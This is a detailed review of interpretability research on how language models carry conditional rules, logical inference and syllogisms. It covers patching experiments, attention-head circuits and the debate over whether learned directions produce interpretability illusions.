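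This also explains the one miss, Qwen3-8B in Tamil, where the prompt with both changes altered the answer 57% of the time instead of the required 60%. Changing only the number gives "cat" whether a layer carries the condition or the answer. In Qwen, that change worked at least 95% of the time from layer 23 on, so differences of single items decided which layer the criteria applied to. For Tamil that was layer 25, but it would have met them at layer 23.

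The 18 combinations are weaker evidence than 18 independent confirmations would be, because they share one bank of 250 items and the same English answer words, and each was run only once. But the pattern in Gemma-3-4B also appeared with the answers "block" and "allow", with two-token answers such as "snow leopard" and "tree frog", and with a rule that has three outcomes ("dog" for 5 or more, "cat" for 2 to 4, "cow" for 0 or 1). For the three-outcome rule, Thavarasa and Sukumar rotated the three words instead of swapping two. When they copied from a prompt whose number was in the middle range and whose rotated rule gave the answer "dog", the base answer changed from "dog" to "cat" 98% of the time. The middle layers can therefore carry which of three ranges applies, not only a yes or no.

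The evidence for other conditions is weaker. The researchers also tested thresholds of 3 and 7, membership of the set {2, 3, 5, 7}, and whether a letter is a vowel, but they copied only from prompts with a different number or letter. Such a copy changes the answer whether the layer carries the test result or the answer word. For the thresholds of 3 and 7, the effect was strongest at layers 27 and 29, well after the answer word had replaced the test result in the main experiment. The effect had reached 97% by layer 21 in every case, so a shared test is plausible, but this experiment does not isolate one.

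### A truth value or a number?

The four prompts also don't show exactly what the middle layers carry. A vector that held the number 3 would produce the same results as one that held "condition false", because the base run could still compare 3 with 5.

Two findings in Gemma-3-4B suggest that the model uses the condition's truth value. Patching at the digit's position had the most effect at layers 14 and 15 and none by layer 20. Thavarasa and Sukumar infer that the model evaluates the condition at the digit and moves the outcome to the last position. They also learned a single direction that separates true from false. Patching along it produced 67% of the full change in the score difference between the two words, compared with 3% for a random direction of the same length.

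Neither finding rules out that the model passes on the number itself. The first shows when the information leaves the digit's position, but not what form it takes. The second could also come from a direction that tracks the number's size, since that would separate the numbers above 5 from the rest too.

Patching between prompts with different thresholds would show whether the vector carries the truth of the condition or the number itself. Thavarasa and Sukumar acknowledge this but did not run the test. Suppose an experimenter copies the vector from a prompt with "greater than 3" and the number 4 into a prompt with "greater than 5" and the number 2, where the answer without the patch is "cat". If the vector carries "condition true", the answer should become "dog". If it carries the number 4, the answer should stay "cat", because 4 is not greater than 5.

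### Looking for a router

Thavarasa and Sukumar looked for the routing in the layers where the answer word appears. They first patched attention heads, adding them one at a time in order of effect, once with the prompt that swaps the words and once with the prompt that changes the number. The two lists of heads were almost the same, sharing the first five of six heads in Gemma-3-4B, all six in Qwen3-8B and nine of ten in Gemma-3-12B. Heads that specialised in the mapping should have appeared only in the list from the word-swap prompt. The overlap is expected if heads at this depth mostly deliver a word that the model has already chosen.

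In Gemma-3-12B, patching ten selected heads moved the score difference 58% of the way to its value in the other prompt, but patching every head in those layers moved it only 9%, so the remaining heads must largely cancel the effect. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) reports similar opposition in small Pythia models that had to infer rules such as "A if the two numbers add up to more than 7, otherwise B" from four examples. In one setting, removing six heads that worked against the correct answer raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%. Guessing would give about 50%, so these models had barely learned the task.

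The second method searched for a direction in the residual stream that carries the choice between the two words. If v is a direction of length 1, patching along it changes the base vector h to

h + v · (v · (h′ − h))

where h′ is the vector from the other prompt. Everything perpendicular to v stays as it was. A training procedure chose v on 48 examples so that this patch would reverse the answer, and the researchers tested it on 32 others. It worked every time in all three models. In other words, its interchange intervention accuracy (how often a swap changes the output as the explanation predicts) was 100%.

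They then used the same direction on prompts with "fox" and "owl". It reversed at most 1.3% of the answers in Gemma-3-4B and none in the other two models. But when they kept "dog" and "cat" and translated the rule, the English direction reversed 97–100% of the answers in Tamil and 99% in Chinese. (They tried this only in Gemma-3-4B.)

The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose v points from "dog" to "cat", and the two dog/cat prompts differ by 4 units along it. The patch then moves the vector by all 4 units, which reverses the answer even though v has nothing to do with rules. The two fox/owl prompts may also differ by 4 units, but along a direction from "fox" to "owl". If that direction is perpendicular to v, then v · (h′ − h) is 0 and the patch does nothing.

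In the Gemma models, the learned directions partly line up with the difference between the two answers, with cosines of 0.15 to 0.39. These are far higher than expected by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. Thavarasa and Sukumar conclude that the apparent router is largely the answer itself. This seems a little strong, since even the highest cosine, 0.39, accounts for only about 15% of a direction's squared length. In Qwen3-8B, the cosines are below 0.1, so the direction is specific to the word pair in some other way.

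Training on one pair might have made the search too narrow, so they also trained on dog/cat and block/allow together in Gemma-3-4B. A single direction reversed both pairs every time but still failed on fox/owl. On "flag" and "approve", which resemble "block" and "allow", success ranged from 0% to 46% depending on how many directions the search could use.

A search that is free to choose its direction can pass a swap test without finding the intended part. With only the first word pair, all three models would have seemed to contain a router. Individual attention heads have also failed this check. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) reports that removing one such head from a Qwen model that does arithmetic on times damages the answers, and that restoring the head's activation repairs most of the damage. But copying the activation from an addition prompt into a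 subtraction prompt does not make the model add.

The test has not been checked in quite the same way. Thavarasa and Sukumar did copy the truth value between prompts with opposite mappings, but the four prompts for each item use the same two words. They do not report copying a truth value between prompts with different words, such as from a dog/cat prompt into a fox/owl prompt.

### Routing by lookup

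The models answered the fox/owl prompts correctly with the same weights, so those weights must be able to route more than one pair. The searches covered only straight directions, at most eight at a time, at one layer and at the last position. An attention head could do the routing by matching the outcome of the test against information stored beside each possible answer. The matching would be general, but the head's output would contain only the word it copied, so it would leave no reusable direction there.

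*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces a lookup of this kind in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt lists sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after each pleasant experience and "bar" after each complaint, then ends with a new sentence to label, without stating the rule. Attention heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence (pleasant or complaint) to the position of the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in the upper layers attend to labels whose stored class matches that of the new sentence, and copy them.

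Gao and Gao separated the matching from the copying by changing the prompt in two ways. When they swapped the labels "foo" and "bar" throughout, 86% of the effect in Qwen3-4B passed through the vectors that the upper-layer heads copy. When they kept the labels but replaced one example's sentence with one from the other class, most of the effect passed through the keys, which determine where the heads attend. No single head was essential. Copying the outputs of twenty of these heads from the prompt with the replaced sentence produced about 60% of the full change.

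If dog/cat prompts worked this way, the results from both methods would be consistent. The heads would use the truth value at the last position as their query, and the key at each "dog" or "cat" in the examples would encode "condition true" or "condition false". Replacing the words with "fox" and "owl" would change only what the heads copy. Patching the keys at the example answers would test this.

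However, Gao and Gao did not study written instructions, and their models failed to learn rules about digits from examples alone. On a set of prompts whose features the models could not pick up, including such rules, manually writing the class onto the labels raised accuracy from 50% to 71%. A written rule may supply the missing class, but neither study tested that.

The lookup also depends on repeated labels. With one example of each class, the model found the right label about 20% of the time, and with six, 96% of the time. A signal that some label has appeared twice makes the upper-layer heads attend to the labels. Without that signal, they put most of their attention on the first position of the prompt. A rule given without examples names each answer word only once, so the model may need another mechanism to carry it out. Thavarasa and Sukumar always included eight examples, so their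 experiments do not show how the models would carry out the rule without them.

Measuring heads instead of directions can reverse the asymmetry. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) compared two groups of heads across seven datasets. The heads that identify the set of possible labels overlapped more between datasets than the heads that work out which label applies. Both studies' findings can be true because a model can reuse a head even when the vectors that head writes differ for every pair of words.

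### Conditions that move between lists

The dog/cat experiments moved the outcome of a test, but Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) moved the condition itself in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. They gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a list of items and a request for one of them, such as the fruit among a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen. At the end of the prompt, some heads in the middle layers attend mainly to the item that meets the condition.

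The researchers copied these heads' queries, which set what the heads look for, from one prompt into another. The first prompt asked for the fruit in a list, and the second asked for the vehicle in a different list. If the queries carry the condition "is a fruit", the model should now pick the fruit from the second list, which is not the answer to either prompt.

Changing one head was often not enough, because others compensated. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a procedure to select a small set that worked together, and it chose 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total. Replacing their queries made the model pick the intended item in 86.3% of 512 cases. The same 79 heads also carried conditions they had not been selected for, with mixed success:

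| Condition | Success |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86.3% |
| Person's profession | 83.6% |
| Country of a landmark | 57.6% |
| Person's nationality | 50.4% |
| Word that rhymes | 4.1% |

Asking the model to recall the people's nationalities before it read the list raised that figure to 62.5%. A query for "from China" can only match if the model has already stored the nationality at the person's position. Rhyming tasks failed almost completely, and the heads' attention also missed the right items when examples required counting letters or using alphabetical order.

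The queries seem to carry the first prompt's condition and not just its answer. A query for the answer "plum" would also match a peach better than a scooter, so the researchers copied queries from prompts that asked for a fruit but listed none. The success rate was still 80%. In another experiment, they also exchanged the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, and the model chose the unrelated item 78% of the time. When they added the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" together, the model picked whichever of the two was in the list in 65% of cases, so adding two conditions works roughly like OR.

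When Sen Sharma and colleagues prevented the 79 heads from reading the list, accuracy fell from 100% to 22.5%. Doing the same to 79 random heads left it at 99.6%. But the heads selected for two related tasks mattered much less. Without them, the model still counted the matching items correctly in 89.8% of cases and correctly determined whether any item matched in 98.6%, so other parts of the model must do most of the counting and checking.

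In Gemma-2-27B, conditions also transferred between prompts in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai, with success rates of 76–85%. This transfer is broader than any in the dog/cat experiments, and the models are larger. But a filter head's task is easier. The item that passes the test is also the answer, so one head can match and copy it in a single step. The dog/cat rule requires the model to test a number and output a word. It also has an "otherwise" branch, which the filter tasks lack, so the model must output a particular word even when the condition is false.

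### When the question comes first

The models answer about equally well whether the question comes before or after the list. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct picks the right object 99.32% of the time in either order. But when the question comes first, the attention queries hardly carry the condition. In Gemma-2-27B, transfer of the condition between two prompts falls from 82.4% to 5.5% when both put the question first.

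When the question comes before the items, the model can judge each item as it reads it and leave a mark at the item's position. Sen Sharma and colleagues removed these marks by replacing each item's vectors with vectors for the same word in a neutral text. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first but stayed at 96% when it came last. They also rearranged the marks, and with the question first, the model chose the item that now carried one. Programmers make the same choice between "eager" evaluation, which computes a result as soon as its inputs are available, and "lazy" evaluation, which waits until the result is needed. The model seems to use both methods to some extent, since some information about the condition still reaches the queries when the question comes first.

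Thavarasa and Sukumar always put the rule before the number, so their models could test the condition as soon as they read the digit. If the number came first, the model would have to test the condition at a later position, and the comparison might no longer be separate from the choice of word.

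## How does a language model draw a conclusion from "A implies B"?

Without its "otherwise" branch, the dog/cat rule becomes a plain "if A, then B", which supports fewer conclusions. Suppose that all anyone knows about a list is that if a number on it is greater than 5, it has "dog" beside it. There are four ways to combine this with a second fact, and only two are valid. (The antecedent is the "if" part and the consequent is the "then" part.)

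| Form | Second fact | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The number is greater than 5 | It has "dog" beside it | Yes |
| Denying the antecedent | The number is 5 or less | It does not have "dog" beside it | No |
| Affirming the consequent | It has "dog" beside it | The number is greater than 5 | No |
| Modus tollens | It does not have "dog" beside it | The number is 5 or less | Yes |

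In standard logic, "if A, then B" rules out only one combination, A true and B false. Three remain: both true, both false, and A false with B true. If A is true, only the first is possible, so B must be true. If B is false, only the second is possible, so A must be false. But if A is false, B can still be true or false, and if B is true, A can still be true or false.

Adding "and every other number has 'cat'" also rules out the case where A is false and B is true, which makes all four forms valid. In everyday speech, people often assume this second half. A child who hears "if you finish your dinner, you can have ice cream" will expect no ice cream if they don't finish. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts such sentences with "biscuit conditionals", such as "if you're hungry, there's soup in the fridge", where the soup is there either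 way. A language model learns from text full of both kinds. Modus ponens is valid on every one of these readings of "if", so getting it right doesn't show which one the model uses.

### Finding the rule, then the fact

*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) traces how three models solve small logic problems. In a typical problem, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and the facts are that A and D are true and B is false. If the question is about C, the model should write a short proof that starts with the relevant fact (A is true), then gives the rule, then concludes that C is true. If the question is about E, the proof should start with D. When D is false, the correct answer for E is "undetermined", since concluding that E is false would be denying the antecedent.

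Each prompt began with a few solved problems. On a version that used only "or", Gemma-2-9B wrote a correct proof about 83% of the time and Mistral-7B about 70%. Gemma-2-27B reached 86% on the full version, which also has rules with "and". Most of Mistral-7B's mistakes involved the "or" rule, and it got 96% of the questions about E right. When the models made a mistake on an "or" question, their first word was already wrong, for example B instead of A, so Hong and colleagues focused on how the models choose that word.

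They changed the question from C to E, left everything else as it was, and patched one attention head at a time. In Gemma-2-9B, 13 heads stood out, and they fell into four families:

| Family | Heads | Position it attends from | What it mainly attends to | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the rule | 4 | The variable in the question | The end of the matching rule | Over 85% |
| Moving the rule | 3 | The colon before the answer | The variable in the question | About 50% |
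| Processing facts | 4 | The colon | The sentence with the relevant fact | About 60% |
| Deciding | 2 | The colon | The variable that starts the proof | About 80% |

The weights are averages for one representative head per family and exclude attention to the solved problems. The figure for the deciding head covers only questions the model answered correctly.

At the C in the question, a locating head finds the C in "A or B implies C" and stores information about the rule. A moving head carries this information to the colon, where the fact-processing heads attend mostly to "A is true" and a deciding head picks out A.

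Hong and colleagues tested these roles by changing other parts of the prompt. Swapping the order of the two rules doesn't change the answer, but it should misdirect a head that finds a rule by its position. When they patched in keys from the swapped prompt, the locating heads' keys had the largest effects. They also made A false and B true, so that the proof should start with B. In Mistral-7B, the fact-processing heads' keys and the deciding heads' queries then mattered, but the deciding heads' keys did not. Apparently, earlier heads process "true" and "false" rather than the deciding heads themselves, and the result determines what the deciding heads attend to.

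Most of this work starts only once the model has read the question, as with Sen Sharma and colleagues' lists when the request came last. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B also reuse their locating and deciding heads a few words later, when they write out the rule itself.

The circuit in Gemma-2-27B is similar but less strictly sequential, since some of its fact-processing heads affect the output without going through the deciding heads. It also has heads that attend to the words "and" and "or". These words can change which fact the proof needs. If A is true and B is false, A makes "A or B" true, and B makes "A and B" false. Hong and colleagues had less computing power for this model, so they tested its circuit less thoroughly.

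### What the 13 heads are sufficient for

Hong and colleagues tested whether the heads they had found were enough by giving the model the question about C while holding every other attention head at its output for the question about E. They then measured how strongly the model preferred the right first word, as a share of its normal preference. A negative figure means the model preferred the word that would answer the question about E.

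| Heads allowed to respond to the question | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −100% | −100% |
| All four families | 94% | 98% |
| All except locating | −97% | −102% |
| All except moving | −40% | −99% |
| All except fact-processing | 17% | −25% |
| All except deciding | −111% | −89% |

The four families together restore nearly all of the preference, and the circuit fails if any one of them is missing. But the frozen heads still supply everything the two prompts have in common, including the rules and the truth of each fact. The test therefore shows that a few heads can redirect the model from one question to the other, not that they can solve the problem from scratch. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this, and count a component as part of the reasoning circuit only if it responds to the question.

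This circuit also does not cover a whole inference. To start the proof with A, a model has to find the right rule and a fact that settles it, but it does not have to conclude that C is true until the end of the proof. The first word is also not enough to tell how the model reads "implies", because a model that took it to mean "if and only if" could start the proof in the same way. In the questions used for the analysis, D was always true, to stop the models from skipping the step of finding the rule. The analysis therefore traced the circuit for "D implies E" for modus ponens, but not for the case where D is false and nothing follows.

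### Do threshold neurons take part?

Every hand-built circuit for AND and OR in ReLU networks relies on neurons that switch on at a threshold. In Gemma-2-9B, the MLP layers, which contain such neurons, seemed to matter little. Hong and colleagues scored each patch from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model behaves as if asked the other question), and most MLP layers scored below 0.1. Only the first MLP layer scored higher, and earlier research suggests this layer mainly refines the representation of each token.

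This is good evidence that no later MLP layer, on its own, determines which rule the question is about. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the inference. Replacing C with E changes where the relevant information is, and only attention heads can move information between positions. The facts stay the same, so this patching cannot detect a neuron that switches on because A is true. Several MLP layers could also share a function, in which case patching them one at a time would make each look unimportant.

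The sufficiency test doesn't settle the question either, because Hong and colleagues let all the MLP layers run freely. They regarded these layers as part of the path between attention heads and thought that freezing them would disrupt the flow of information. The 94% was therefore achieved by 13 attention heads together with every MLP layer in the model. Patching the MLP layers between prompts in which A and B have swapped truth values would be more informative, but Hong and colleagues report that experiment only for attention heads.

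However, a transformer can solve this kind of problem without threshold neurons. Hong and colleagues trained a small model with three layers, three heads per layer and no MLP layers, and it got every test problem right. The evidence suggests that attention heads find the rule in Gemma-2-9B, but it doesn't settle which part of the model checks whether a fact is true.

### A small model that mixes the steps

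The three-layer model learned only this task, from two million problems with slightly longer chains of rules. Each problem has one plain chain, such as "P implies T" followed by "T implies S", and one chain that includes "and" or "or".

When the question is about the plain chain, the second layer already computes the first word of the answer. A simple classifier could read that word from the residual stream at the question's variable with more than 97% accuracy. The third layer then puts over 90% of its attention on that position and passes the word on. When the question is about the other chain, the third layer puts less than 5% of its attention there and attends to the rules and facts instead.

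A signal from the second layer controls which of these happens. It points one way for questions about the plain chain and roughly the opposite way for questions about the "and"/"or" chain. Subtracting the average plain-chain signal made the model answer as if the question had been about the "and"/"or" chain. Adding it to questions about the "and"/"or" chain moved more than 95% of the third layer's attention to the question's variable. The model still failed to give the first word for the plain chain over 90% of the time, because the earlier layers had not put the answer there.

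This is a fairly clean stored rule, but the steps around it are less separate than in Gemma-2-9B. For an "or" question, this model's first two layers already favour a true variable, and the third identifies which variables belong to the rule and refines the choice. Gemma-2-9B finds the rule first and then the fact.

The less modular model was more accurate, so a model doesn't need a tidy sequence of steps to do this task well. Beyond that, the comparison is hard to interpret because the two kinds of model differ in size, training and components, and the problems differ in length.

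### Evaluating a formula

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of logic in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Their 20,000 pairs of problems cover 11 types of rule, including De Morgan's laws and double negation. A typical prompt states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks whether C is true. Harder problems require the model to work out an intermediate result first.

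To find out when the models use each part of the prompt, the researchers took one layer at a time and replaced its output at the positions of the facts, the expression or the query with an average over the whole prompt. Disrupting the facts did the most damage in early layers, the expression in middle layers, and the query in late layers. The three ranges overlap, and a few early layers matter for all three parts, so the results support this order but not exact boundaries.

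The order of the stages could have followed the order of the text, so Chen and colleagues repeated the experiments with the expression before the facts. The stages moved closer together but kept their order in all four models. This control is useful, but different computations can produce the same order of stages. A model can work out the value of the expression while reading it only when the facts come first.

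These experiments also found effects from MLP layers, in the same order as the other effects. Averaging out everything an MLP layer writes about the facts is a much broader intervention than swapping C for E, and it removes information that both of Hong and colleagues' prompts would share. The contrast supports the suspicion that Hong and colleagues' swap was too narrow to reveal what MLP layers do. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own results show when these layers matter, not whether they store truth values, compute "and" and "or", or do something else.

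None of the 11 rule types contains "implies". The models are given truth values and have to evaluate a formula, which is a different task from inferring something from a conditional, even though logicians treat "A implies B" as equivalent to "not A or B". If A is false, that formula is true whatever B is. Knowing that A is false is therefore enough to evaluate the conditional, but not to infer whether B is true, even when the conditional is known to be true.

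The models may not be applying the named laws either. By De Morgan's law, "not (A and B)" is equivalent to "not A or not B", but a model can solve a prompt that contains only the second formula without using this equivalence. Some formulas can be evaluated without any facts, since "A or not A" is always true and "A and not A" is always false. When the facts came first, Qwen3-8B got 98.7% of problems of the first type right but only 64.0% of the second. A model that applied both as general laws would not do so much worse on one of them.

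Chen and colleagues analysed a pair of problems only if the model solved both versions, the original and one with a change that reverses the answer. This makes the patching results easier to interpret, but it restricts them to successes, and the share of successes varied a lot:

| Model | Pairs with both answers right, facts first |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.4% |
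| Mistral-7B | 35.1% |

Independent 50/50 guesses would get both answers right 25% of the time. The Llama and Mistral samples may include many lucky guesses, so their results are weaker evidence than the Qwen results.

Experiments on attention heads support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues sorted heads into those that mark boundaries between parts of the prompt, those that gather information within a part, and those that attend to the earlier words "True" and "False". In the Qwen models, removing heads with any of these roles reduced accuracy far more than removing random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell to about the same level whichever role they removed, and in Mistral-7B even removing random heads reduced accuracy severely.

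The positions of the facts still had some influence in late layers, after most of the information had moved elsewhere, and this influence was stronger for types of problem that were harder for a model (an average correlation of 0.45). Chen and colleagues suggest that a model goes back to the facts when it can't fit everything required into a single forward path. This explanation is reasonable, but a correlation across rule types can't establish it.

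### Judging all four forms

Neither of these studies compares the two valid forms with the two fallacies. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, did so with more than 10,000 short arguments. A model might read that if a cup is warm, it is blue, that the cup is blue, and that it is therefore warm, and has to answer 1 for valid or 2 for invalid. (This one affirms the consequent.)

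They looked for the smallest part of a layer's activations that preserves the model's judgements. For a single direction u of length 1, they replaced the activation h at every position with

μ + u · (u · (h − μ))

where μ is the average activation on unrelated text. Only one number per position survives this. In Gemma-4-12B, one direction out of 3,840 dimensions was enough at layer 21 of 48. In Qwen3-8B, two directions out of 4,096 were enough at layer 22 of 36. Averaged over the two models, accuracy stayed between 96% and 99%, even with invented words and with phrasings that the search had not used. Removing only these directions reduced accuracy to about 50%, which is chance, but largely spared multiplication, word recall and factual knowledge.

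Kean and Boix-Adsera describe this as a core machinery for logic, but they may only have found where the model carries its verdict. One number can hold "valid" or "invalid" but little else, and the layers before it run undisturbed, so they could already have computed the verdict. Separate classifiers also began to detect validity from the activations at around the same depth. The apparent router in the dog/cat experiments was similarly hard to distinguish from the answer it was supposed to select. The directions do carry more than the choice between "1" and "2", since removing them did little harm to the model's performance on factual questions with the same two answers. In a two-dimensional version for Gemma-4-12B, the four argument forms also fall into partly separate clusters, so the directions may carry some information about the form as well as the verdict.

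An argument of this kind is valid if the second fact affirms the "if" part or denies the "then" part, and invalid in the other two cases. The layers before the verdict could work this out from two yes-or-no signals, one for whether the fact is about the "if" part and one for whether it affirms the part it is about. The argument is valid exactly when the two signals agree. This is the same pattern as the swapped dog/cat rule, which no single threshold unit can compute. Kean and Boix-Adsera's classifiers could read both signals from the middle layers, but nobody has traced how the models combine them. A model could also learn this pattern as a shortcut for judging arguments without being able to produce a conclusion itself.

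### Striking out the middle term

"All A are B" works much like the conditional "if something is an A, it is a B", so *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests the same four forms with both kinds of sentence. Two "all" sentences can also form a chain. If all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C.

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 Medium, a larger sibling of GPT-2 small, completes such an argument after the words "therefore, all A are". They counted an answer as correct if the model gave C a higher probability than B. The model did so 67% of the time, in roughly these steps:

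1. Some attention heads favour B, because the first sentence continues "all A are" with B.
2. Other heads detect that B has occurred twice and store this at the second B.
3. At the position of C, a head in layer 11 attends to the second B and writes a signal that lowers B's score.
4. Later heads carry this signal, along with information about C, to the end of the prompt, where C overtakes B.

Ablating the heads in this circuit reduced the model's preference for C, and keeping only those heads fully restored it. The circuit also worked with numbers instead of letters, and with "each … is" instead of "all … are".

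Kim and colleagues point out that this looks more like correcting an error than like applying a rule of inference. The model starts to repeat the first sentence and then suppresses the term that has appeared twice. B would also be a true answer, because "all A are B" is one of the premises. Answering C gives a statement that is not already among the premises, and the circuit favors it without any evident representation of one group being contained in another.

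An invalid argument would be a good test of this reading. If all A are B and all C are B, nothing follows about whether A are C, and of the letters B and C, only B gives a true completion. A model that only rules out the repeated letter would still choose C. But Kim and colleagues tested 15 forms, all of them valid. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for the four forms on which the model was at least 60% accurate, none of which contains a negation. On forms with "no" or "not", accuracy ranged from 4% to 59%, and where it was 4%, the model almost always chose the repeated term.

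Similar suppression appears in other small models, including Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B. In Qwen2.5 models, it happens at the last position instead of at C. The largest of these models has 1.5 billion parameters, and it is unknown how far the account applies to much larger ones.

### When beliefs interfere

Whether an argument is valid depends only on its form, so replacing the letters with words should make no difference. Kim and colleagues tested the circuit on arguments with true premises, such as "all humans are mortal", and false ones, such as "all people are blond". Ablating the circuit hurt performance on both. Keeping only the circuit largely restored performance when the premises were true, but not when they were false. Other heads must therefore contribute when an argument conflicts with what the model has learned about the world.

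They also changed only the subject, A, which doesn't affect whether C or B is the better completion. With letters, this left the average difference between the two scores unchanged. With words, the difference shrank by 0.66 on average. This suggests that associations with particular words affect the computation, though the effect varied too much between examples (a standard deviation of 1.27) to be a uniform penalty.

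Much larger models have the same problem on a different task. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked models to judge whether syllogisms were valid. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered without writing out its reasoning, it recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion, but only 61% of those with a false one.

For each layer, they subtracted the model's average activation when it answered "invalid" from its average when it answered "valid". They did the same for "false" and "true" in a task about plain statements. In the later layers, the two directions were similar, with average cosines of 0.48 to 0.64 in the two main models. Comparisons with two unrelated distinctions, such as harmless against harmful, gave cosines between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding or subtracting the truth direction in certain late layers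 also reversed many of the models' verdicts on validity.

The overlap cannot be the whole explanation. Beliefs tended to interfere more in models with more overlap, but asking the models to reason in writing greatly reduced the interference without significantly changing the overlap. Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to separate the two judgements by adding the average difference between activations in the validity task and the truth task. In Qwen3-14B, this almost removed the interference and raised accuracy from 86.5% to 96.7%. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, it reduced the interference by about four-fifths, so mistakes depended less on whether the conclusion was true, but accuracy only rose from 81.6% to 82.2%.

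## When can an explanation pass its tests and still be wrong?

Much of the evidence so far comes from copying an internal state from one run into another and checking whether the answer changes as an explanation predicts. The apparent router for the dog/cat rule passed this test every time, but failed when the answer words changed. Passing this test can also mislead in ways that are harder to notice.

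### Matching a program to a network

Causal abstraction is the formal version of this idea. A program explains a network if changing a variable in the program always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching internal state in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) expresses activation patching, circuit analysis and several other methods in these terms.

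Here is a program for the dog/cat rule:

1. Set t to "true" if the number is greater than 5, and to "false" otherwise.
2. Output "dog" if t is true and "cat" if it is false.

Suppose someone proposes that a certain state in a network matches t. An interchange intervention tests this with a base run and a source run. It replaces t's value in the base run with its value from the source run, and makes the matching swap in the network. If the base number is 8 and the source number is 3, the program now outputs "cat". If the network also outputs "cat", the two agree on this pair. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which they agree.

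Suppose the state really holds the result of a comparison with 6. Ten digits give 100 pairs of base and source. The program and the network disagree only in the ten pairs where the source is 6, so the IIA is 90%. An experimenter who happened to leave 6 out of the sources would get 100%.

The experimenter also has to choose what to swap. A whole layer usually carries too much information, so a method called distributed alignment search (DAS) trains one or a few directions until swapping along them makes the network give the program's answers. The search for a router worked similarly.

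### A patch through an unused path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a search can go wrong. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden numbers, here called d, m and c. On normal runs, d and c are both +1 if the condition holds and −1 if it doesn't, while m is always 0. The output is

2m + c

and a positive output means "dog". Nothing reads d, so it carries the condition without affecting the answer. Changing m would affect the answer, but m never changes. Only c does any work.

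| Run | d | m | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition false | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 (cat) |
| Condition true | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (dog) |
| False, with c copied from the true run | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (dog) |
| False, patched along the diagonal of d and m | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 (dog) |

The last row comes from the usual formula for patching along a direction. The diagonal is v = (1, 1)/√2, and the two runs differ by (2, 0) in (d, m). This difference has a component of length √2 along v, so the patch adds 1 to both d and m. The patch's effect comes entirely from m, even though the runs differ only in d.

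This patch has an IIA of 100%, the same as patching c. But c still carries "false", and the network reaches its answer through a path it never uses on a normal run.

Real MLP layers have many directions like d. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream with 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on the stream. Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in a task where Mary and John go to a store, John hands something over, and the model has to name the recipient. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced this behaviour to attention heads that detect which name appeared twice and later heads that copy the other name. The MLP layer between these two groups of heads seemed to contribute almost nothing.

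| What the experimenters patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

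A fall of more than 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average. In the MLP layer, patching one learned direction had a large effect, even though patching the whole layer slightly helped the right answer. Most of that effect vanished when the part of the direction that cannot influence the output was removed. In the residual stream, where the earlier analysis had placed the signal, the learned direction kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal.

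### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024).

Wu and colleagues first object that an IIA of about 4% means the method failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the fall in preference, because several components often share a job and three with this much influence would together reliably flip the answer. Wu and colleagues point out that a fall of 50% can be trivial, such as a probability going from 0.505 to 0.5025. But in this case GPT-2 typically favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, and a fall of 46.7% would reduce that to about 6 to 1.

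Wu and colleagues also apply the check for disconnected parts to the small network, using inputs of 1 and 5. Copying c from the second run into the first gives the correct output of 5. Removing the disconnected part of c's direction reduces the output to 1.8, so the check would reject the path the network actually uses. However, they get 1.8 by leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remaining vector to that length gives 5. The diagonal of d and m also gives 5 when its disconnected part is removed and the rest is rescaled. The check therefore fails in this network because it accepts both paths, not because it rejects the correct one.

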